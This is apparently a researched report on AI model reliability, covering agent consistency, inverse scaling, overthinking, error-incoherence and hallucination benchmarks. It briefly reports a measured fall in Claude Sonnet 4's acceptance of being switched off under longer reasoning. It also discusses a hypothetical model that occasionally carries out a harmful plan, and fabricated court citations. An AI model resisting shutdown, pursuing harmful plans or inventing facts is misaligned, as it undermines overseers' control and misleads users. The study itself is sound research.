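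An automated audit flagged about 3% of the answers graded wrong as possibly correct or defensible. Grading errors are a bigger concern for the best models, because a faulty answer key counts against every model that gives the right answer and makes up a larger share of the errors when a model makes few others. Some of the roughly 11 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly fails may reflect errors in the exam.

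### Consistency and accuracy in agents

Each exam question needs a single reply, but companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' consistency has kept up with their accuracy. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of the 165 research-assistant problems in GAIA and 26 airline customer-service cases in τ-bench.

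If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Rabanser and colleagues combined this with measures of whether the agent takes similar steps each time, handles rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and accurately estimates its chance of being right. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

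The published scores support a milder version of this claim. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the three least accurate agents average 24% accuracy and 0.72 for reliability, while the three most accurate average 79% and 0.85. Reliability had less room to rise, partly because most agents already cope well with faulty tools, so it is fairer to compare how far each measure fell short of a perfect score. The more accurate group's failure rate is 73% lower, and its shortfall in reliability is 46% lower. Reliability therefore lags behind accuracy, but its improvement is larger than "small" suggests.

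Some widely repeated figures from this work are out of date. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first draft, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The formula scored a task as zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. With the formula corrected, scores on the tracker range from 55% to 87%. The Princeton team also found that agents could sometimes access GAIA's answers, and closed the loopholes.

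Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, which limits what we can conclude from it. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently, while an agent that solved about half scored 0.55. An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring perfect consistency, but reply that agents are nowhere near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

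They also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to go about a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency could also come from failing the same tasks every time. Models with reasoning training were generally more reliable than models without it, though their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

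Agents are bad at recognising their own failures. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after every task. Newer models' average confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had got wrong. The tracker's most accurate agent rated a success higher than a failure only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

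The study used two sets of tasks and one agent setup per model, so other tests are a useful check. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed on all three tries rather than at least one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers newer models on 507 business tasks, with 20 tries at each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent, succeeding on 58.3% of single tries with a 46.9% chance of 20 successes in a row. If its failures were spread evenly across tasks, 20 successes in a row would be practically impossible. It ranked fifth for accuracy but second for reliability, so a model's accuracy ranking can understate its reliability.

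Most of these tasks are too hard for failures on them to count as absurd errors. They are indirectly relevant to easy tasks because a long task consists of many small steps. An agent that gets each easy step right 99% of the time will complete 50 of them without an error only 61% of the time.

In their post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that an agent working alone where the stakes are high needs to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, although they acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years.

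Even on that assumption, the recent progress on easy questions is encouraging. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, the single-try failure rate on Humanity's First Exam fell from 12.8% to 2.7%. Reaching 0.1% would take roughly two more cuts of the same proportion, though the remaining errors may be harder to eliminate, as GPT-6.2 Astra's seem to be. Confirming such a low rate would also take a much larger test. Each model made 3,264 tries at the exam, and even if every try had been at a different question, a perfect score would barely be enough to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

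## Cases where larger models or longer reasoning do worse

Longer reasoning lowered Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score on the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam. If the drop wasn't chance, it is an example of inverse scaling, in which performance on a task falls as models get larger or as a single model works longer on its answer (uses more test-time compute). The two forms need separate evidence. They also have different remedies, because a user can often turn the reasoning up or down, but the developer settles a model's size before anyone uses it.

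If either form were common on easy tasks, further scaling could add absurd errors instead of removing them.

### Larger models

The best-known evidence about size comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Entrants made 99 submissions, which the organisers tested on models whose training compute varied more than 100,000-fold. Eleven tasks won third prizes, but none won the $100,000 grand prize, largely because no entry made a strong case that the failures would matter in the real world. The winning tasks were easy for people, since hired workers agreed with the answer keys on at least 98% of the examples they checked. Most of the models were too weak for their mistakes to count as absurd errors, but it still matters that larger models did worse.

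One of the winners was Memo Trap. A typical prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". A larger model has learned the saying better, and this can outweigh the instruction. Suppose the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" over "fonder" by 20. A small model that would otherwise favour "fonder" by 10 to 1 then favours "heavy" by 2 to 1, but a large model that would otherwise favour "fonder" by 1,000 to 1 still favours it by 50 to 1. Accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model.

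In Hindsight Neglect, another winner, the model must say whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He takes the bet and wins. On average the bet returns 0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70, so the answer is no. But the prompt starts with ten solved examples in which every good bet happens to win and every bad bet loses. Small models answered more or less at random. Larger ones picked up the pattern and judged the bet by its outcome, so they did worse than chance. GPT-4 later got every question right.

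McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes for the eleven trends. Memorised text can override an instruction, as in Memo Trap, and solved examples can mislead the model, as in Hindsight Neglect. A model can also do an easier task that resembles the real one. For example, a model asked what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, will choose "dog" if it misses the "not". A model can also imitate human mistakes in its training text.

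The evidence for this last cause is weak. It comes from a logic task called Modus Tollens, in which the right answer to every question is "yes". A small model that always says "yes" scores 100% without using any logic, while a larger one that tends to say "no" scores close to zero. Scores fell from about 100% to about zero as models grew in most model families, but that could reflect a change in the models' default answer more than a loss of ability.

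### Trends that turned upward

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the eleven tasks to Google's PaLM models. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell as the models grew and then rose again in the largest. Performance rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four.

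They speculate that many of the tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do only the easier task, so it is wrong more often than if it guessed. A large model can do the real task and ignore the distractor. Hindsight Neglect fits this explanation well.

McKenzie and colleagues replied that, despite the upturn, large PaLM models still did worse than small ones on three of the six tasks, including Memo Trap, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge this. However, the remaining failures were often easy to reduce. On four tasks, performance had kept falling up to the largest model, but it no longer did so on any of them when the prompt included one solved example. When the example also showed the reasoning steps, accuracy on Modus Tollens was nearly perfect at every model size.

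Some later models do well on these tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of them. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect. Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with reasoning than without, although o3 and o4-mini improved as they reasoned for longer. These results don't compare models of different sizes, so they can't show that the old trends have gone. But they do show that at least some tasks on which larger models once did worse are now close to trivial.

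Claims of inverse scaling by size still appear. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes 115 problems from standard benchmarks on which larger open models do worse than smaller ones. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. But the problems appear to have been selected because they show this pattern. They made up 4% to 11% of each benchmark, and some problems would show the pattern by chance even if size made no difference. The result is compatible with larger models doing better on most questions, and the larger Llama models had lower error rates in Vendrow and colleagues' measurements.

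### Longer reasoning

Gema and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in test-time compute, and had to build new tasks to find it. On ordinary school arithmetic, longer reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. Their tasks are of four types:

- counting two objects while ignoring irrelevant mathematics or computer code
- predicting a student's grade from facts about the student's life, some of which have little to do with grades
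- solving logic puzzles with many interlocking clues
- answering questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it minds being switched off

The counting questions come closest to testing for absurd errors. In one, you have a board game and a video game, but you aren't sure what type either one is. There is a 13% chance that they came from abroad. Your friend thinks it very unlikely that you have more than 38 games. There is a 61% chance that the board game came from your friend and the video game from your friend's friend. Your friend also thinks the number of games is probably divisible by 2. How many games do you have?

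Claude Opus 4 gave the correct answer, 2, when reasoning was off. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote several times that the answer might simply be 2, but kept returning to the percentages. It then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, partly on the grounds that 26 is even and less than 38.

The answer to all 2,500 questions of this kind is 2, and Opus 4 got nearly all of them right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, it fell to about 80%. Distractions about philosophy or psychology had little effect, so irrelevant text alone doesn't cause the drop. Accuracy seems to fall only when the distraction looks like material for a calculation.

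OpenAI's models failed differently. On the questions with mathematical distractions, o3 and o3-mini were nearly always right, however long they reasoned. On the Python version, o3 improved with longer reasoning, but it still scored lower than Opus 4 did after Opus 4's accuracy had fallen. The o3 model also did badly on trivial questions worded like famous puzzles. One describes a room in which two people probably share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate, probably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. That explanation is inferred from o3's scores, since OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' full reasoning.

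The grade predictions show the same drift towards irrelevant details, although a wrong prediction is hardly an absurd error. Study time is by far the best predictor of grades in these data, with a correlation of 0.73. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day and had a grade of 7.3 out of 10. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short reasoning budget and 5 with a long one, as it gave increasing weight to the student's sleep and nine daily hours of exercise. When the prompt included some other students' real grades, the problem disappeared for nearly every model.

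The questions about a model's attitudes have no right answers, so they can't show absurd errors either. Most trends on these questions were flat or unclear. The clearest exception was that the share of Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning.

### Whether length causes the errors

Long reasoning could be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. For example, a model might get stuck on one try in five. When stuck, it writes ten times as much as usual and is wrong half the time. Otherwise, it is always right. Its long answers would be much less accurate than its short ones, but cutting them off early would not make it more accurate. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites a hypothesis of this kind, in which a flawed start leads to a long attempt to recover.

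Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways, and only one of them answers this objection. In their "natural" setup, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every question contributes equally to each rank, so harder questions can't explain the pattern. But a model can get stuck on one try at a question and not on another, so confusion could still explain it.

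In the controlled setup, the researchers told the model roughly how many tokens to use, tested every question at every budget, and compared the average accuracy for each budget. Because they chose the budgets beforehand, the model's confusion on a particular try couldn't affect its budget. The table compares the two setups.

| Task | Researchers request longer reasoning | Length varies on its own |
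|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractions | Opus 4 falls from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 stays nearly perfect | Opus 4 falls by a similar amount; DeepSeek-R1 falls from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting, Python distractions | Opus 4 falls to about 80%; o3 improves | Opus 4 falls less; o3 shows no steady trend |
| Grades, no examples given | Opus 4 and several others get worse; Qwen3-32B improves | Mostly flat or unclear |
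| Logic puzzles | Four of nine models improve; the others show no clear trend | All nine models get worse |

The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that Claude has trouble with counting, but it does undermine the most dramatic results. R1's fall from 70% to 30% appears only in the natural setup, as does the decline across all models on logic puzzles. Requesting longer reasoning on those puzzles helped some models. The most likely explanation is that models write more when they get confused by a puzzle.

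One weakness of the controlled prompt is that it told models, in capital letters, that they must use all of their tokens, which might suggest that a simple question is harder than it looks. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a gentler version that said the model need not use the whole budget. The Claude models' accuracy on the mathematical version still fell as the budget grew. This doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of mentioning a large budget, but the distinction makes no practical difference to someone deciding how much reasoning to ask for.

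### Overthinking

Researchers often call unnecessary reasoning overthinking. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms, both of which involve a model that keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly. In the verbose form the model still gives the right answer, while in the harmful form it ends up with a wrong one. They cut off the reasoning of five open models after each step on questions about pictures and made the model answer immediately.

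On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, each model gave a wrong final answer between 4% and 8% of the time even though it would have answered correctly if stopped earlier. One model, VL-Rethinker, scored 82.4% with no reasoning and 83.6% with its usual reasoning. It would have scored 90.7% if stopped each time at the first point where it would have been right.

Nobody could achieve that last figure in practice, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key. It also counts lucky guesses as correct. A model that guessed independently at each of ten stopping points on a four-option question would be right at least once 94% of the time. But luck probably isn't the main explanation, since harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are easier.

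Logical errors and misreadings of the picture caused most of the reversals, and calculation errors caused few. This may help explain why reasoning did so little for the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam. A model that re-examines a picture it has already read correctly may misread it the second time. Stopping all reasoning earlier saved a lot of computation but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

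In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made two open models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose until the reasoning reached about 12,000 tokens, then slipped. The published accuracies are impossible for 60 problems answered once each, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. On another set of problems, the models did best with about 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems and around 8,000 on the hardest.

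In one case, a model had correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided it might have overcounted and changed its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 reversals from right to wrong and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. But adding the word "Wait" can itself lead a model to doubt its answer. They found a similar decline in accuracy when answers ran long without any prompting, which suggests that the word isn't the whole cause, but here too the model may have written more because it was already confused.

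### Newer models

Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Results on later models are milder, but they come from different tasks, so they test whether longer reasoning generally hurts, not whether the counting failure persists. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) concerns words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on context. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at the highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower at its highest setting than at its second highest, and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower at high than at low, but neither model's score varied by more than 0.024 across all its settings.

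In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate with more reasoning up to the second-highest setting, but the highest setting didn't improve accuracy further. Newer models usually follow this pattern, with large early gains and then a plateau, sometimes with a small dip.

Answer length seems to have particularly little effect on accuracy for easy questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared longer and shorter answers to the same questions. Length made the most difference on questions that the model got right only some of the time. On easy ones, accuracy stayed high at almost every length and dropped slightly for the longest answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers tests of whether models can work out what other people believe. Slow reasoning hurt performance on the complex tests, but extra effort made no significant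 difference on two simpler ones.

Longer reasoning can therefore turn a right answer to an easy question into a wrong one, but it usually doesn't. The clearest cases come from tasks that researchers designed to provoke it, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. For absurd errors, the plateau in accuracy may matter more than the drops, because once a model reaches it, more reasoning won't remove the remaining errors.

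### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Total accuracy also hides a change in the kind of errors that remain. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between tries. They call this share error-incoherence, and calculate it from two quantities. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other:

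- error = bias² + variance
- error-incoherence = variance ÷ error, after adding up each quantity over all the questions

The simplest case is a test that a model either passes (1) or fails (0). If it fails a fraction e of its tries, its average score is 1 − e, which is e below a perfect score. Its bias² is therefore e², its variance is e(1 − e), and the two add up to e. A model that fails 30% of its tries has a bias² of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so its error-incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 70%. If it fails every time, its error-incoherence is zero. Hägele and colleagues use this pass/fail calculation for coding tests and a probability-based one for multiple-choice questions.

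Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. Suppose an older model takes a test of ten questions. It always fails two of them, fails another two half the time, and always passes the rest. Its average error is 0.30, of which 0.25 is bias² and 0.05 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 17%. A newer model always passes the two questions that the older one always failed, but is otherwise the same. Its average error is 0.10, split equally between bias² and variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The newer model is just as consistent as the older one on every question, but inconsistent errors make up a larger share of its smaller total.

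Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, on science questions, coding problems and questions about the models' attitudes. Where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, their errors were less consistent. Hard questions explain some of this, because models write more on them. But when the researchers split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was still much less consistent, although about equally accurate.

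One possible reason is that small random differences accumulate. If each reasoning step has a 1% chance of sending the model in a new direction, about 90% of tries will still be on the original path after ten steps, but only about 13% after 200.

The paper's summary, that longer reasoning makes failures less coherent, holds for the lengths that models produce on their own. But when Hägele and colleagues requested more reasoning on the science questions, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The link between length and incoherence may arise because attempts that go wrong are both longer and more erratic. Requesting more reasoning is therefore unlikely to make a model much less consistent, but an unusually long answer may be a useful warning sign.

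Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on the easiest group and tended to become less consistent on the hardest. The trend on the hardest group was noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not follow it. On the hard questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, as in the example of the ten questions.

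Absurd errors occur on easy tasks, so the first trend is the relevant one, though a question on which a model reasons briefly may not be easy for a person. The trend suggests that the elementary errors that survive in larger models will increasingly be errors they make every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam fit this pattern. For a question with variance v, the chance of at least one success in four tries exceeds the chance of four successes by 4v − 2v², or roughly 4v. Applying this to the published scores gives GPT-6.2 Astra an error-incoherence of about 5%. However, greater accuracy doesn't reliably bring greater consistency, since the figure is about 25% for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, even though Flash-Lite makes ten times as many errors.

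Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues also expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure gives only limited support for this, because it shows whether a failure recurs on the next try, not whether the failure had a purpose. A model that carried out a competent and harmful plan on one try in a hundred and did its job on the others would have an error-incoherence of 99%.

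### Combining several answers

Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers reduces inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that fails 30% of its tries, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and leave the bias² at 0.09. The total error would fall from 0.30 to 0.111, and about four-fifths of the remaining error would be consistent.

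Results on other models are mixed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found that combining several answers significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy on a set of 100 problems. With 20 answers per problem, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 14 hard problems but lost 18 easy ones. The net loss of four could easily be chance, but the 18 lost problems show that voting can also overturn a right answer.

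Agents often can't use this remedy at all, because their failed tries have real effects.

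## Hallucination rates in reasoning models

Longer reasoning lets a model check its work, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. A model that lacks the fact can say so, which researchers call abstention, or it can answer anyway. Several results in 2025 suggested that reasoning models were more likely than other models to answer anyway. If reasoning training causes this, it could add one kind of absurd error while removing others.

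### When a hallucination is an absurd error

Most hallucinations aren't absurd errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines them as plausible falsehoods and distinguishes them from nonsense, which leading models rarely produce. If a model dates an obscure court ruling to 1962 instead of 1963, it has missed a hard question, and an expert could make the same mistake.

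An error is different when the model could easily have declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most people don't know the date either, but nearly all of them are aware that they don't.

Inventing a source is a similar failure, and it has become common in court. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One sanctions order cost the attorneys more than $110,000 for 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The increase doesn't show that models are getting worse, since lawyers probably use them more and judges have learned to check for fabricated citations.

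Kalai and colleagues also count answers that contradict the prompt itself, and some of these are plainly absurd. In ten tries at counting the D's in "DEEPSEEK", V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. (In the working that Kalai and colleagues quote, it dropped an E, which didn't affect the count of D's.)

A hallucination rate counts both absurd and ordinary errors, so it can rise even if absurd errors don't become more common.

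### The 2025 findings

OpenAI (2025) published results for o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about people whose answers are publicly available, when it released the two models in April 2025. The hallucination rate was 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

These figures are almost certainly percentages of all the questions, and the remainder are questions the model didn't answer. OpenAI described PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if the figures were shares of attempts, the right and wrong answers would add up to 100% for each model. They add up to 63%, 92% and 84%. The last two columns of the table are based on reading the figures as shares of all the questions.

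| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered, it got 41% of the extra ones right, which would be unsurprising if o1 had skipped them because it was unsure. The totals can't prove this, because o3 could also have done worse on some questions that o1 answered correctly. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and said the cause needed more research.

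o4-mini answered more questions than o1 but got fewer right, so answering more often doesn't explain its result. OpenAI says smaller models hallucinate more because they know less about the world.

o1 had the lowest rate of the three and is also a reasoning model, which weakens the common claim that these figures show reasoning raises hallucination. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, an analysis from June 2025, adds that GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had also started to decline to answer less often and hallucinate more. GPT-4.5 declined less often but hallucinated less, possibly because it had more factual knowledge.

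DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison, because R1 and V3 share a base model. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors, had both models summarise the same articles for *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. Its own detector flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's.

The gap between R1 and V3 was much smaller when other language models judged the summaries. Depending on which two models judged, they flagged 3.1% to 4.4% of R1's summaries and 2.0% to 3.0% of V3's. Across about 1,000 articles, that is a difference of 11 to 14 summaries, compared with a difference of about 104 with Vectara's detector. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1 and flags anything below 0.5. The median scores were nearly equal, at 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, and Vectara suspects that R1 wrote many borderline summaries.

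Vectara's detector flagged OpenAI's o1 for hallucinations more often than GPT-4o, but the other judges flagged it less often. Vectara concluded that it was too early to blame reasoning.

Late in 2025, Vectara introduced a harder test with over 7,700 articles. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 3.3%. These models differ in far more than reasoning. The test's instructions also forbid inference and outside knowledge, so true details that the article doesn't contain can count as hallucinations, which may raise the rates of models that readily connect facts.

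### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucination in two stages, starting with pretraining. A model trained on enough text stops making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but it can learn a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern, only if the date appears in that text.

To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate when used to sort an equal mix of valid and invalid statements. This holds if there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities are roughly accurate. Birthdays meet the first condition, with 364 wrong dates for each right one.

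"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method from Alan Turing for estimating what a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the training text, there are probably many more that never appear. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. More text would make some of these facts common, but it would also add new ones that appear only once, so scale alone is unlikely to eliminate these errors.

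However, a model that always said "I don't know" would make no such errors. The second stage of the argument is that later training doesn't teach models to say it more often because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", even a random birthday with a 1/365 chance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

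Reinforcement learning with the same scoring would also teach a model to guess rather than abstain. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question: one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two "I don't know"s. The average score is 0.125, so the lucky guess scores +0.875 against the average and the other seven attempts score −0.125 each. Training then makes both the wrong answers and "I don't know" less likely. If each wrong answer scored −1, the average would be −0.5, and "I don't know" would score +0.5 against it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which reinforcement learning did reduce abstention, even on questions that have no answer.

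Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points by their formula, although their text says two. They want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when all the others reward guessing.

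OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 and the newer model −4.

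On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 51 more of every 100 questions than the newer model but got only two more right. Answering more questions gained o4-mini almost nothing, whereas a fair number of o3's extra answers on PersonQA were correct. Both o4-mini and the newer model reason before answering, so reasoning training doesn't prevent a model from abstaining often. But the newer model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered and should have abstained much more often.

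The comparison shows that a developer can cut wrong answers by two-thirds while losing almost no right ones. Benchmark grading is a plausible cause of the guessing, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

### Accuracy and hallucination on AA-Omniscience

One of the main current tests of factual knowledge penalises guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, most of them hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The models can't search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. If c answers are correct, p are partly correct and i are incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then:

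- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It excludes questions that the model got right, so even a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate.

Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the highest index, at 67, and the highest accuracy, at 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong and answers the other 9% only partly or not at all. Its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or about 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with the same hallucination rate and an accuracy of 40% would get 34% of the questions wrong.

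Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of about 4%, which Voss describes as the lowest among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 65%, or its index would exceed the 64 of the third-placed entry. It must therefore get only about 2% of the questions wrong and leave at least a third without a full answer. Fable gives more right answers but at least five times as many wrong ones. Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who can't check the answers, though others might prefer Fable.

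A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything, so a low rate isn't impressive by itself. In mid-2026, according to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. Recognizing when to decline can also be easier for a model with little knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in the language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to judge whether that is enough to answer. This may partly explain why Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not reliably less prone to hallucinate.

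Performance has still improved quickly. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and the best scored 4.8. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the progress.

Google's models changed the most. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions. Carbon appeared about a year later with a hallucination rate of 4%. Both are reasoning models, and the revised question set can hardly explain such a large drop.

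Anthropic, by contrast, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, so answering more often did not help, at least when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

The incentives have begun to change too. In Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Under those weights, a model that gets half the questions right and a fifth wrong can expect to gain from another guess only if the guess is more than about 62% likely to be right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies to only one part of one ranking.

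### The same model with and without reasoning

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. Three tests come closer by comparing a single model with reasoning switched on and off.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite sources, and a judge model searched the web to check whether each source existed and supported the claim. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) includes a comparison on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In *HalluWorld* (2026), models can answer some questions by reading the supplied context, but must work out what would happen next to answer others.

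| Test and model | Error rate without reasoning | Error rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| HalluHard, GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| HalluHard, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.3% | 68.4% |
| HalluWorld, Claude Opus 4.6, reading the context | 3.7% | 1.7% |
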